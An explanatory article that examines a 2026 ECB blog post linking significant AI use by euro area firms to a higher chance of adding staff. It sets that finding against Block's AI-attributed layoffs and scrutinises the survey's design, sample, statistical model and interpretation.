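# The 2026 ECB survey finding that AI-using firms hire more, and what it says about Block's layoffs

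## What was published in March 2026, and why was it set beside Block's layoffs?

Economists disagree about whether artificial intelligence (AI) will leave companies with more employees or fewer. In early 2026, two announcements six days apart gave each side something to cite. The first came on 26 February from Block, the American company behind the payment services Square and Cash App. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said Block would cut its staff from over 10,000 people to just under 6,000. "Intelligence tools have changed what it means to build and run a company," Dorsey wrote in Block's *Q4 2025 Shareholder Letter*, and he predicted that most companies would make similar changes within a year. People cited the announcement as evidence that AI is already replacing office workers in large numbers.

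The second was a post on the blog of the European Central Bank (ECB), the central bank of the countries that use the euro. In *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 4 March, ECB economists Lebastard and Sondermann (2026) used a regular business survey to compare euro area firms that use AI with firms that do not. They reported that firms making significant use of AI were about 4% more likely than non-users to be adding staff. The finding spread as the claim that AI creates jobs. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ put a more cautious version in the title of its report that day, *AI may be creating instead of destroying jobs for now*.

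Lebastard and Sondermann did not write about Block. Their introduction mentions American reports of thousands of job cuts, with Amazon and Target as examples, and the survey answers they used date from the second and fourth quarters of 2025, before Dorsey's announcement. Others made the connection, including the journalist Jon Martindale. In *AI creates jobs, data from bank survey shows* (2026), published on the technology site Tom's Hardware, he opened with Block's cuts, asked whether companies were right to attribute such layoffs to AI, and answered with the figures from the March blog post.

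Block was an obvious case to compare with the survey. Axios' *Mass layoffs* (2026) called it the latest high-profile company to link a smaller headcount openly to AI, and listed it with the 16,000 job cuts Amazon had announced the month before. European companies had also cited AI. According to Bloomberg Government's *Companies Are Warming Up to Saying AI Is the Reason* (2025), the German airline Lufthansa told investors in September 2025 that it would cut 4,000 administrative jobs by 2030, partly because of AI, and the Dutch bank ING cited AI a few weeks later when it put nearly 1,000 positions at risk.

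On the day of Block's announcement, the ECB's president, Christine Lagarde, told a committee of the European Parliament that AI was raising productivity in the euro area but had not yet brought the waves of redundancies that people feared (Korany and Canepa, 2026, *ECB sees no wave of AI-led layoffs yet, Lagarde says*, Reuters).

### Why a central bank studies hiring

The ECB makes monetary policy for 21 countries with about 358 million people, and aims to keep inflation at 2% over the medium term. Its standard tool is the short-term interest rate at which it lends to commercial banks (ECB, 2015, updated January 2026). A higher rate makes loans more expensive, so households and firms borrow and spend less and prices rise more slowly. A lower rate has the opposite effect.

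Jobs matter to this work because they affect prices. The ECB's *Employment and the strategy review* links the two through pay and spending. When firms can't fill their vacancies, they offer higher pay and pass some of the cost on to customers. When people lose their jobs, they spend less, and prices rise less. The bank's legal mandate also covers employment, though as a subordinate aim. In *Navigating inflation and employment in an era of supply shocks and AI*, Executive Board member Isabel Schnabel (2026) described the ECB's support for employment as conditional on price stability. She also called it an unresolved question whether AI will add to what workers can do or replace them. A central bank that gets this wrong will misjudge how fast wages will grow.

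The unemployment rate is a poor guide to whether AI is making European firms more reluctant to recruit. *Low unemployment, plenty of labour* (Arce and Sondermann, 2026), published five days after the March blog post, showed that since mid-2022 euro area firms had advertised fewer jobs without laying people off, so demand for workers weakened while unemployment stayed close to its record low. An effect of AI on recruitment could stay hidden in the same way, and an economist would have to ask firms about it directly. Lane (2026) also warned, in *AI and the euro area economy*, that firms could shed more workers in a recession because AI offers them a substitute for labour.

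The March blog post is not a statement of the ECB's position. The ECB publishes posts by its staff and by Executive Board members, and Lebastard and Sondermann's carries a notice that the views are the authors' own and not necessarily the bank's. RTÉ passed this caveat on to its readers. Martindale credited the finding at the start to "economists working at the European Central Bank" but at the end to "the ECB report".

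Philip Lane, another member of the ECB's Executive Board, repeated the finding in a speech on 23 March. But he judged the ECB's evidence on AI and jobs to be inconclusive overall, and mentioned that very large companies, in their regular conversations with the bank, were citing AI as one of the main reasons for a lacklustre employment outlook.

### How AI can lower or raise a firm's headcount

Economists use the term "displacement" for the loss of jobs to a technology, as when software takes over work that people did and a firm needs fewer of them. In *AI and the US labour market*, Moder and Pommer (2026) use a framework from the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo that also includes an opposing effect. A new technology makes firms more productive, and a more productive firm may want more workers. Total employment rises or falls depending on which effect is larger, and theory alone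 cannot show which one is.

Displacement can happen without dismissals, because a firm can leave a post empty when somebody retires or resigns, or drop a plan to recruit. Arce and Sondermann describe European firms doing this in mild slowdowns, for reasons unrelated to AI, and note that employment protection in Europe typically shields long-serving staff from dismissal. A firm that has found software to do part of the work could do the same, and this attracts far less attention than an announcement like Dorsey's. If a firm's workforce would have grown without AI but instead stays the same size, there is no event to report.

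AI can also increase a firm's need for staff. Somebody has to choose the tools, connect them to the firm's systems and check their output, often while the old way of working continues. Lower costs may allow the firm to cut its prices and sell more, which creates more work in the tasks that AI does not do. AI may also help the firm develop a product it could not have offered before. Lebastard and Sondermann suggest explanations of this kind for their result. They found that firms using AI for research and innovation accounted for the overall growth in staff, while firms using it to reduce labour costs hired less and laid off more.

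These effects can occur together in one firm. Suppose a bookkeeping business has 20 employees, 12 of whom keep the accounts of 360 shops, or 30 shops each. The owner buys an AI tool that reads invoices and enters them in the books, and each bookkeeper can now handle 45 shops. Eight bookkeepers are enough for the existing clients, so the other four are no longer needed. The owner dismisses nobody, but two bookkeepers retire, two leave for other jobs, and the owner replaces none of them. The owner then hires one person to run the tool and catch its mistakes, which leaves the firm with 17 employees.

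Over the following year, the owner passes on some of the savings in lower fees, and 90 more shops sign up. The firm now has 450 client shops and needs ten bookkeepers to serve them, so it hires two more, bringing its staff to 19. Because the accounts are now up to date every evening, the owner can also sell cash-flow forecasts, which the firm never had time to prepare, and hires two advisers to write them, raising the headcount to 21.

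A researcher who telephoned in the first few months would have accurately recorded that the firm was shrinking, and one who telephoned at the end of the year that it was growing. Neither would have learned that the firm employs two fewer bookkeepers than it used to, although it serves a quarter more shops. The growth also depended on customers. If the lower fees had attracted nobody and the forecasts had found no buyers, the firm would have stayed at 17. And if the 90 new shops left a competitor across town, that competitor may have let bookkeepers go, so the growth of the firm with the AI tool would be weak evidence about employment in the town as a whole.

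### Three questions in one debate

Much of the argument over Block and the survey treated three separate questions as one: whether firms that use AI are growing, whether AI is causing that growth, and whether AI caused a particular layoff.

Researchers can find out whether AI-using firms are growing mostly by surveying enough of them. They record how much each firm uses AI and how its staff numbers have changed, then compare users with non-users. The March blog post is most useful on this question, but its answer depends on which firms count as users. Lebastard and Sondermann found no significant difference between non-users and all AI users taken together. They found the positive result once they separated frequent users from occasional ones.

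It is harder to establish whether AI causes the growth, because the bookkeeping firm might have grown anyway. Suppose a new shopping street nearby had brought in the 90 extra clients, and the owner had bought the AI tool to keep up. A survey would still show a firm that uses AI and has more employees than before, but the growth would have led to the AI. To distinguish the two cases, one would need to know how the firm would have fared without the tool, which nobody can observe. Lebastard and Sondermann compared firms that were alike in size, age, sector, country, turnover and several other respects, which removes some of the other explanations but not those the survey did not ask about.

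Whether AI caused Block's layoffs depends on what the company would have done without AI tools. It might have kept all, some or none of the 4,000 jobs. An average across thousands of European firms is weak evidence about this, because the average can rise even if some of the firms make deep cuts. Better evidence would come from inside Block and show which tasks the tools took over, who used to do them, and what other pressures management was under. Martindale brought up such pressures and borrowed the phrase "AI washing" from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. It means attributing layoffs to AI when other causes did more to bring them about.

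Any combination of answers is possible. In the first version of the bookkeeping story, AI raised the firm's headcount from 20 to 21. If the owner had dismissed four bookkeepers at the outset instead of waiting for people to leave, those four would still have lost their jobs because of AI, and the owner would have been honest in telling them so. Another owner might dismiss the same four people after losing the firm's largest client and falsely blame AI. Headcount figures from other bookkeeping firms would not show which owner was telling the truth.

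Martindale and Dorsey, on opposite sides of the argument, each used evidence about one question to answer another. Martindale concluded from hiring among European users of AI that businesses were using the technology "as a scapegoat", which is a judgement about why particular employers cut jobs. Dorsey used what Block had seen internally to make a forecast about the majority of companies. That forecast is the part of Dorsey's letter that a survey of firms could in principle confirm or refute. But Dorsey gave it a year, until late February 2027, and the latest survey answers behind the March blog post are from the end of 2025.

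## Which firms did the survey ask, and what did it ask them?

The March blog post is based on the Survey on the Access to Finance of Enterprises (SAFE). The ECB and the European Commission launched it in 2009 to learn whether firms can get the loans and other funding they need, and most of the questions still concern finance. In 2025 the ECB added a few questions about AI to two rounds. The same interviews already covered changes in staff numbers, so the bank's economists could compare the two sets of answers.

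### How SAFE works

SAFE ran twice a year for most of its history and has run every quarter since 2024. Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues, in *Adoption and investment in AI across the euro area* (2026), put the usual sample at about 6,000 firms in 12 countries: Austria, Belgium, Finland, France, Germany, Greece, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Portugal, Slovakia and Spain. The other euro area countries are smaller and have less than 3% of the area's employees. Some rounds survey about twice as many firms, but the ECB asked its AI questions in two of the smaller rounds.

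According to the ECB's *Survey on the access to finance of enterprises* (2025), a guide to the survey's methods, a polling company draws firms at random from a business register, with set numbers for each country, size class and sector. Interviewers reach most of them by telephone (82% in the first quarter of 2025), and the rest answer online. Interviewers ask for the general manager, financial director or chief accountant, whoever knows most about the company's finances. That person is better placed to answer questions about loans than questions about AI. A finance director knows how many people the firm employs, but may have only a rough idea of how often colleagues in sales or design use a chatbot.

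SAFE covers industry, construction, trade and most private services. It excludes farming, finance, insurance, public administration, education, health care and businesses with no employees besides the owner. The sample could therefore have included Lufthansa but not ING, which is a bank.

The ECB weights firms' answers so that each country, sector and size class counts in proportion to the number of people who work in it. A large firm's answer therefore affects the published percentages far more than a small firm's, and a statement that 70% of firms use AI is more about where people work than about the typical firm.

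### The questions on AI and on staff numbers

In June 2025, interviewers for the second-quarter round of the ECB's *Survey on the Access to Finance of Enterprises in the euro area* asked firms whether they had ever invested in AI or were doing so at the time, and what share of their total investment over the past year had gone to AI. Of the firms, 34% had invested in AI at some point, and these firms put an average of 5.6% of their investment into it.

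The December 2025 questions were about firms' use of AI. Interviewers first listed what counts as AI: predictive tools such as machine learning and image recognition, generative tools such as chatbots, and robotic process automation, which is software that carries out repetitive computer tasks. Because the definition includes this software, a firm that automated its invoicing years ago and has never tried a chatbot could count as an AI user.

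Respondents then answered the question on which the 4% finding depends: "How would you assess the use of AI technologies in your firm?" They could choose between no current use, very infrequent or experimental use, moderate use and significant use. The questionnaire, the European Commission and ECB's *Survey on the access to finance of enterprises, 2025 Q4*, includes explanations of terms such as "credit line" and "fixed investment" for interviewers to read out if a respondent is unsure, but it doesn't explain "moderate" or "significant".

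Respondents had to decide for themselves whether to judge their firm's AI use by the number of staff who use it, the hours they spend on it, the money it costs or the importance of the work it does. A six-person design studio where everybody uses an image generator every day might call its use significant. A manufacturer with 2,000 employees might answer "moderate" even if a machine-vision system checks every part it ships, because most of its staff never use the system. Some respondents may also have compared their firm with its competitors. Ferrando and colleagues report that around 80% of firms underestimate how many similar firms have invested in AI, by about 18 percentage points on average. Such a firm could mistake ordinary use for significant use.

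Executives' answers line up with whether their firms had invested in AI, even though "significant" is a loose label. *What separates firms that use AI intensively from firms that don't?* (Chaloupka, Lalinský and Lopez-Garcia, 2026) found that more than 84% of significant users had invested in AI, compared with 33% of moderate users.

SAFE measures hiring with one item in a list of company indicators. Interviewers asked whether the number of employees had increased, remained unchanged or decreased since October 2025, but not whether AI had contributed to the change. A firm that grew from 10 people to 11 would have given the same answer as one that grew from 1,000 to 1,500, and a firm that replaced 50 departing clerks with 50 programmers would have answered "unchanged".

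The December round also included an experiment in which interviewers told half the firms how many similar firms had invested in AI. They did so after asking about AI use and staff numbers, so the information cannot have influenced those answers.

### How many firms use AI, and how much?

Around 70% of euro area firms use AI to some degree. In the ECB's *Survey on the Access to Finance of Enterprises in the euro area* for the fourth quarter of 2025, 33% used it very infrequently or experimentally, 31% moderately and 7% significantly, while 27% did not use it. Lebastard and Sondermann put the share of users lower, at two-thirds, probably because of weighting, since the unweighted counts of firms give almost exactly their figure.

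Ferrando and colleagues do not list how many firms gave each answer, but readers can work this out from the number of firms that received each follow-up question. Of the 5,067 firms in the December round, 3,268 used AI. Interviewers asked 4,614 firms, including 2,914 AI users, why they did not use AI or did not use it more. They skipped this question for significant users and for firms that had answered "don't know".

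| Answer on AI use | Number of firms | Share of sample (%) | Share after weighting (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not in use | 1,700 | 34 | 27 |
| Infrequent or moderate | 2,914 | 58 | 64 |
| Significant | 354 | 7 | 7 |
| Don't know | 99 | 2 | 2 |

Excluding the 99 firms that did not know whether they used AI, 3,268 of 4,968 firms (66%) used it. Weighting raises this figure because large firms are more likely to use AI.

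Among firms with fewer than ten employees, 41% do not use AI at all, compared with 13% of firms with 250 or more. Significant use is 7–8% in every size class but varies much more by sector. In information technology and research, 28% of firms are significant users and only 9% are non-users, while in construction 4% are significant users and 34% are non-users. Among firms no more than five years old, 15% report significant use, about twice the share among older firms. But these young firms make up just 3% of the sample, about 150 firms, so the 15% figure may be based on around two dozen significant users.

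AI use also varies widely between countries, ranging from 85% of firms in the Netherlands to 52% in Italy. Significant use reaches 23% in the Netherlands and 18% in Belgium, compared with 7% across the euro area. Germany and France have similar shares of non-users, but 47% of German firms use AI moderately or significantly, compared with 22% of French ones.

The measured share of firms using AI depends heavily on what counts as use. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, reports that about 13% of euro area firms used AI in 2024. The ECB cites this figure but warns that it is not directly comparable with SAFE's. The Eurostat figure is a year older, and SAFE also counts firms that have only tried AI in a pilot project. Without those firms, SAFE's share of users falls from about 70% to 38%.

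Far fewer firms invest in AI than use it. Lebastard and Sondermann put the share that invest at "a mere quarter" and point out that a firm can use online tools without investing. The ECB's own report on the same round gives 34%, and weighting may again explain the gap, since 47% of large firms had invested. Either way, AI use at many firms probably means little more than staff opening a chatbot in a browser, which is one reason to separate significant users from the rest before looking for an effect on jobs.

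### How many firms are behind the 4%?

The March blog post and the related ECB papers give different sample sizes. The post originally gave the number of participating firms as 3,500, which the ECB corrected to 5,000 on the afternoon of publication. The exact number in the December round was 5,067. The "around 6,000" in Ferrando and colleagues' paper is the approximate size of a normal round.

The notes to the post's charts refer to about 5,300 firms. That number fits the June round, which had 5,367 participants, some of whom may have skipped a question. If the number is from June, it applies to the results on AI investment, which come from that round. The results on AI use come from December, so they cover at most the 5,067 firms interviewed then.

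The 4% finding depends most on the 354 significant users, a number that appears in none of these places. Lebastard and Sondermann compared staff numbers at these firms with those at non-users. The 354 firms are spread over 12 countries, an average of about 30 per country. The December round included only 383 firms with 250 or more employees. The published shares suggest that 7–8% of these were significant users, which would be about 30 firms. The total sample of 5,000 is therefore a poor guide to how precisely SAFE can measure hiring at large companies that rely heavily on AI.

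### Do only 15% of AI users want to cut labour costs?

Interviewers also asked firms that use AI why they do so, and gave them five reasons to choose from. Lebastard and Sondermann report that "only 15%" of these firms cite reducing labour costs. They argue that this is too few to offset the hiring at other firms that use AI. The 15% is probably a misreading, and the true share may be about twice as high.

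Interviewers asked each firm for its two main reasons, and their instructions from the European Commission and ECB required exactly two answers. If every firm names two reasons, the percentages of firms naming each one should add up to 200. The percentages that Ferrando and colleagues give for the five reasons add up to 99, as they would if they were shares of all the answers given. In that case, doubling each share gives the percentage of firms that named that reason, since a firm can name the same reason only once.

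| Reason for using AI | Published share (%) | Share of firms if each named two reasons (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Improve core processes | 33 | 66 |
| Improve non-core processes | 28 | 56 |
| Reduce personnel costs | 15 | 30 |
| Support research, development and innovation | 13 | 26 |
| Expand the range of products or services | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 99 | 198 |

The ECB's report on the fourth quarter has nearly the same numbers, but it is unclear about what they measure. In the text, the ECB describes the two most common reasons as "accounting for 33% and 29% of usage", which sounds like shares of answers, but in the note under the chart it calls the figures shares of firms. The report has the same problem with the question about obstacles to using AI. Firms had to give two answers to that question too, but the six percentages add up to 101.

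A later analysis of the same round supports the idea that these are shares of answers. Chaloupka and colleagues report that 40% of firms cited a lack of AI skills as an obstacle, 28% the limited usefulness of AI and 26% incompatibility with existing systems. The ECB's report gives 25%, 16% and 19% for the same obstacles. Chaloupka and colleagues' three figures add up to 94, which would leave only 6 for the other three obstacles if the total were 100. They therefore seem to have counted firms, although they may also have looked at a somewhat different group.

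If the published figures are shares of answers, nearly one in three AI-using firms has lower personnel costs as a main aim, rather than about one in seven. That would be roughly a fifth of all euro area firms. The share of AI-using firms with this aim would be about 42% in trade, instead of the published 21%, and about 18% in information technology and research, instead of 9%.

The correction would weaken Lebastard and Sondermann's explanation for the 4% but would not change the figure, which they calculated from each firm's own answers and not from these totals. They found lower hiring among firms that use AI to cut labour costs. After the correction, this group would no longer be a small minority, and would be slightly larger than the group that uses AI for research and innovation, to which they attribute the overall growth in staff. Some firms would belong to both groups, since a respondent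 could name both reasons.

A firm's reasons for using AI are an imperfect guide to what happens to its staff. A firm can reduce personnel costs by cutting overtime rather than jobs. And the owner of the bookkeeping business described earlier could truthfully have said that the AI tool was meant to improve core processes and expand the range of services, even though the firm ended up with two fewer bookkeepers.

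These percentages also may not describe significant users well, because such firms make up only about one in nine of those that answered the question. The ECB found that firms give similar reasons however much they use AI, but Chaloupka and colleagues, using the same survey round, concluded that significant users more often aim for growth and innovation, while firms at an early stage more often cite lower costs and greater efficiency.

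## What does "4% more likely to hire" mean?

In December 2025, firms making significant use of AI were about four percentage points more likely than comparable firms without AI to report that their workforce had grown since October. The 4% in the March blog post is this difference in probability. It does not mean these firms had 4% more jobs or hired 4% more people.

### What counted as hiring

SAFE records only whether a firm's staff numbers rose, fell or stayed the same, so Lebastard and Sondermann count a firm as hiring when its headcount grows. A firm that only replaces people who leave does not count. Their "layoffs" include departures other than dismissals, because interviewers did not ask how people had left.

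The answers also cover only the seven to eleven weeks between the start of October and the interviews for the ECB, which ran from 19 November to 15 December. Extra staff a shop had taken on for Christmas counted as growth, but recruits due to start at a software company in January did not. The answers probably exclude freelancers too. The European Commission and ECB told interviewers to leave out freelancers and anyone working less than 12 hours a week when they asked how many people a firm employed. If respondents kept to that definition, a publisher that had replaced its freelance translators with AI would have reported no change.

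### How an ordered probit works

The answers "decreased", "unchanged" and "increased" have an order, but the distances between them are unknown. Lebastard and Sondermann used an ordered probit, a model economists often use for outcomes like these. According to EViews' *Ordered Dependent Variable Models*, part of the manual for a statistics program, this family of models goes back to work by Aitchison and Silvey in 1957. The manual's example is education, with four ranks from less than high school to an advanced degree.

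In an ordered probit, every firm has a hidden score for how strongly its circumstances favour growth. Rising sales might add to the score and a worse outlook might lower it. The model then adds a random amount, drawn from the bell-shaped normal distribution, for everything the survey did not cover, such as an unexpected resignation or a good applicant who happened to call.

Two cut-points divide the resulting totals into three ranges. A firm whose total is above the upper cut-point reports an increase in staff, a firm below the lower cut-point reports a decrease, and a firm between the two reports no change. The probabilities are:

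P(increase) = 1 − Φ(upper cut-point − score)

P(decrease) = Φ(lower cut-point − score)

P(no change) = 1 − P(increase) − P(decrease)

Φ(x) is the probability that the random amount is below x. A firm grows if the random amount exceeds the upper cut-point minus the firm's score, so a higher score makes growth more likely.

Nobody observes the scores or the cut-points, so a computer tries different values and keeps those that make the firms' actual answers most probable. One of these values is the coefficient for AI use, the amount that AI use adds to a firm's score. To convert this amount into a change in probability, the economist calculates P(increase) with and without the coefficient, keeping everything else the same. The difference is the marginal effect, which Lebastard and Sondermann show in their chart.

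"Everything else" means the control variables, the factors that the economist holds fixed so that they do not account for the difference found. Lebastard and Sondermann used the following:

- the firm's size, age, sector and country
- changes during the quarter in its turnover, profitability, investment and economic outlook
- the investment it expected to make (over the coming year, according to the post, although the December questionnaire asked about the next quarter).

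Because turnover is on the list, the model compares firms whose sales changed in the same direction. The bookkeeping business described earlier won 90 new client shops after it bought an AI tool, then hired two bookkeepers to serve them. In the model, higher turnover would account for much of that hiring, and little of it would show up in the figure for AI.

### A worked example

Lebastard and Sondermann do not report how many firms grew or shrank during the quarter, so this example uses invented shares: among non-users of a certain size, sector and so on, 20% grew, 65% stayed the same and 15% shrank. If their score is set at zero, the upper cut-point must be about 0.84, because 20% of a standard bell curve is above that value, and the lower one about −1.04, because 15% is below it.

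If the coefficient for significant use is 0.135, significant users with the same values for all the control variables have a score of 0.135 instead of zero. Their probability of an increase is 1 − Φ(0.84 − 0.135), or about 24%, and their probability of a decrease is Φ(−1.04 − 0.135), or about 12%.

| Change in staff numbers | Non-users (%) | Significant users (%) | Difference (percentage points) |
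|---|---|---|---|
| Increased | 20 | 24 | +4 |
| Unchanged | 65 | 64 | −1 |
| Decreased | 15 | 12 | −3 |

The published 4% corresponds to the +4 in the top row, which is a difference in percentage points. Lebastard and Sondermann's chart labels it "percentage marginal probability of an increase in the workforce", and a marginal effect in a probit is a difference between probabilities. In the example, the chance rises from 20% to 24%, a relative increase of 20%. In everyday English, "4% more likely" would mean a rise from 20% to only 20.8%. Calculating the real relative increase requires knowing what share of non-users increased their workforce.

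Other ECB economists have also written "%" where they meant percentage points. *Adopting and investing in AI* (Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues, 2026), an article in the bank's Economic Bulletin, reports that significant users were "21%" more likely than non-users to expect higher turnover. Ferrando and colleagues' longer paper on the survey makes the same comparison with more control variables and reports a difference of 17 percentage points.

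The marginal effect also depends on how likely a firm was to grow in the first place. A coefficient of 0.135 would raise a 5% chance of growth to about 6.5%, and a 50% chance to about 55%. Lebastard and Sondermann's 4% must therefore be either an average over many firms or the figure for a typical one, but they don't say which.

They interpret the result as showing that AI-intensive firms tend "to hire rather than fire". A marginal effect cannot establish this, because it measures the difference between two groups, not whether either group is growing overall. In a bad quarter, for example, perhaps 10% of non-users would add staff and 20% would lose staff. With the same coefficient, about 13% of significant users would add staff and 16% would lose staff. Significant users would still be four points less likely than non-users to lose staff, but more of them would be losing staff than adding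 it.

### Why it is not 4% more jobs

Turning shares of firms into numbers of jobs requires knowing how many people each firm gained or lost. Suppose every firm in the main example has 50 employees, each growing firm adds two people, and each shrinking firm loses two. A hundred non-users, with 5,000 employees in total, would gain 40 and lose 30, growing by 0.2%. A hundred significant users would gain 48 and lose 24, growing by about 0.5%. The four-point difference in the share of firms that grew would then mean a difference of about 0.3 percentage points in job growth.

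The model would give the same 4% even if the significant AI users had lost jobs overall, because a firm's survey answer is "decreased" whether it loses one person or 4,000. If the 12 shrinking AI users had lost six people each instead of two, the significant users would have ended the quarter with 24 fewer employees, while the non-users gained ten.

### All the results in the post

Lebastard and Sondermann ran several comparisons and put a number in the text for only two of them.

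| Firms | Chance that staff numbers rise |
|---|---|
| All AI users, compared with non-users | No significant difference |
| Significant users | About 4 percentage points higher |
| Firms with AI investment, compared with firms without | Nearly 2 percentage points higher |
| Small firms | Higher; they account for the overall effect |
| Large firms | Neutral |
| Firms using AI for research and innovation | Higher; they account for the overall growth |
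| Firms using AI to cut labour costs | Lower |
| Current AI users and investors, one year ahead | No marked difference |
| Firms planning AI investment, one year ahead | Higher |

The first two rows are compatible. Only about one in nine AI users is a significant user, so an extra four points among them would raise the average for all users by less than half a point, too little for a survey of this size to detect. But the first row does not fit Lebastard and Sondermann's conclusion in the post that "the average firm is more likely to take on additional staff" to use and invest in AI. They found this for significant users and for firms that invest in AI, and both groups are minorities.

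Lebastard and Sondermann do not say which firms they compared significant users with. eNCA reported in *AI not hitting European jobs for now* that significant users were more likely to hire "than average", while The Brussels Times reported in *AI not replacing EU workers on a massive scale yet, says ECB* that they were more likely to hire than "occasional users". Non-users are the most likely comparison group, because Lebastard and Sondermann introduce the whole exercise as a comparison of firms that use AI with firms that don't, and Ferrando and colleagues compared each level of use with non-use when they analysed the same survey round.

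The choice of comparison group may not matter much. Suppose 20% of non-users, 20% of all AI users and 24% of significant users grew. Then about 19.5% of the remaining AI users must have grown, so significant users would be ahead of non-users by 4 percentage points and ahead of the remaining AI users by 4.5.

The nearly 2% figure for AI investment comes from the June survey round, so it covers a different quarter from the 4% figure and a partly different set of firms.

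Lebastard and Sondermann give their result on firm size directly after this one, and it is unclear whether it concerns AI investment, AI use or both. The Cyprus Mail read it as a result about investment. If it also covers use, the neutral result for large firms is weak evidence, because a difference of four percentage points among the 30 or so large firms with significant use is roughly one firm.

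Lebastard and Sondermann think many of the people who joined firms using AI for research and innovation were highly skilled, but they acknowledge that they can't tell from the survey alone who these firms hired.

They give no figures in the text for this group or for the firms that use AI to cut labour costs, and their chart covers only two of the five reasons firms could choose. They also do not say whether they compared these firms with non-users or with firms that use AI for other purposes. The second comparison would show which AI users grow more than others, but not whether any of them grow more than firms without AI.

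### One coefficient, two effects

For firms that use AI to cut labour costs, Lebastard and Sondermann report "negative effects on hiring and positive effects on layoffs". These are one piece of evidence, because both effects come from the same coefficient in an ordered probit. A negative coefficient lowers a firm's score, moving it further from the upper cut-point and closer to the lower one. With a coefficient of −0.135 in the worked example, the share of growing firms would fall from 20% to about 16% and the share of shrinking firms would rise from 15% to about 18%.

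In *Ordered Response Models*, Boes and Winkelmann criticise the standard ordered models as too restrictive because the marginal effects can change sign only once from the lowest category to the highest. With three categories, a factor that makes growth more likely must make shrinkage less likely.

Real firms may not behave like that. AI might lead some to expand quickly and others to cut staff. If 25% of AI users grew and 20% shrank, compared with 20% and 15% of non-users, the two differences would roughly cancel out and the coefficient would be close to zero. An economist would report no significant difference, even though AI users were ten percentage points more likely to have changed size. This could explain Lebastard and Sondermann's result for all AI users, and nothing in their post rules it out.

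One way to check is to estimate growth and decline separately. *Institutional Context and the Employment Effects of Artificial Intelligence in European SMEs* (Santos and Molica, 2026) does this for small and medium-sized firms in the December round. It finds AI users were more likely to grow but no less likely to shrink, a combination that an ordered probit cannot produce.

### How precise is the 4%?

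Lebastard and Sondermann publish neither a full table of coefficients nor standard errors, which indicate how far an estimate could be off by chance. Their chart notes do not mention confidence intervals, whereas Ferrando and colleagues draw 90% intervals in their charts. The 4% presumably passed some test of statistical significance, since Lebastard and Sondermann contrast it with the insignificant result for all users, but readers cannot tell which test or by what margin.

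A rough calculation, using 354 significant users, 1,700 non-users and the shares of growing and shrinking firms from the worked example, gives a standard error of about two percentage points and a 95% interval from roughly zero to eight. The true shares, the survey's weights and the control variables would all change this somewhat. Four percentage points of 354 firms is only about 14 firms, so a small number of different answers would move the result noticeably.

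### What firms expected for the following year

Interviewers also asked firms what percentage change they expected in their number of employees over the next 12 months. On average firms expected growth of 1%, according to the ECB, while the median firm expected none. Lebastard and Sondermann analysed these answers with another ordered probit, so they presumably sorted the percentages into increases, decreases and no change. If so, a firm expecting to grow by 1% would count the same as one expecting to grow by 40%.

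Current use of AI and current AI investment made no marked difference to these expectations, so the Brussels Times' statement that heavy users of AI are more likely to hire "in the long term" has no basis in the post. But firms that intended to invest in AI were more likely to expect a larger workforce, however much they planned to spend, and this remained true when Lebastard and Sondermann controlled for the firms' overall investment expectations. They concluded that AI investment was unlikely to cause a pause in hiring over the next year.

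Ferrando and colleagues found somewhat more positive results for current users in the same survey answers. They report in their Economic Bulletin article that significant users of AI expected to increase their staff by 2.8% on average, compared with 0.6% for non-users. The gap of 2.2 percentage points shrank to 1.3 when they compared firms of the same size, sector and country. In the longer paper, they also controlled for recent changes in turnover and investment, and the gap was about 1.1 points, an estimate they describe as imprecise.

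Two differences between the analyses could explain this. Lebastard and Sondermann used only the direction of the expected change, while Ferrando and colleagues used its size, so a few firms with very ambitious plans can raise their average. The note to Lebastard and Sondermann's chart also suggests that they put current AI use and planned AI investment into the same model. Significant users planned to devote 20% of their investment to AI, compared with 4% for non-users. If the model already accounts for these plans, current use may explain little more.

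The survey asked about planned AI investment just after the experiment that gave some firms information about competitors. Ferrando and colleagues report that the experiment raised planned AI investment by nearly two percentage points. Firms had already given their staffing forecasts by then. Because firms were randomly chosen to receive the information, it may have made the link between planned AI investment and expected growth harder to detect, but it is unlikely to have created one.

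Lebastard and Sondermann caution that the results could differ over a longer period. They cite a survey by the ifo Institute, a German economic research organisation, in which many German companies expected AI to lead to some job cuts within five years.

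## Does using AI make firms hire, or do growing firms use more AI?

ECB economists have published a much larger figure than 4% from the same interviews. Ferrando and colleagues subtracted the share of firms that had lost staff over the past three months from the share that had added staff, and got a net 25% for significant users of AI and 0% for non-users. Among firms of the same size, sector and location, significant users were still 21 percentage points more likely than non-users to report a larger workforce. Lebastard and Sondermann also controlled for turnover, profitability, investment and economic outlook, and found a difference of about four points.

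How to interpret the estimate of AI's effect on hiring depends on why it shrinks so much. The smaller figure is better if the extra controls removed the influence of other things, such as a good year for sales, but too low if they removed part of AI's own effect. Some of the difference may also be unrelated to the controls.

### From 21 points to 4

Significant users had a better quarter than other firms in several respects. A net 13% reported higher turnover, compared with 2% of non-users, and they were the only group in which more firms reported rising profits than falling ones. But the 11-point gap in turnover is less than half the gap in hiring. Even if rising sales made a firm 30 points more likely to add staff, turnover would explain only about three of the 17 points between the two estimates. Profits, investment and outlook would explain more, but their contributions overlap because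 they tend to improve at the same firms at the same time.

The models differ too. Lebastard and Sondermann's ordered probit has a single coefficient for significant use, so it cannot capture a pattern in which significant users are more likely to grow but no less likely to shrink. If that is the pattern, the coefficient would understate the difference in growth. Weighting may also matter. Ferrando and colleagues weight firms by economic importance in their regressions on firms' expectations, and if they did so here, a few large employers could have raised the figure. That would be odd, though, because Lebastard and Sondermann found AI to be neutral for hiring at large firms.

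The two figures may not measure the same thing. Ferrando and colleagues describe the 21 points as a difference in the chance of growth, but the number is close to the raw gap of 25 points, which is a difference in net percentages. If the 21 is also a net figure, it should be compared with about seven points rather than four. Using the invented shares from the worked example, the seven is four points more growth plus roughly three points less shrinkage.

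Ferrando and colleagues compared firms' forecasts of staff growth, adding controls in steps. Significant AI users expected growth 2.2 percentage points higher than non-users did. The gap fell to 1.3 points after controlling for firm size, sector and country, and to about 1.1, an imprecise estimate, after also controlling for recent sales and investment. Most of the narrowing therefore came from differences in size, sector and country, and recent sales and investment made little further difference.

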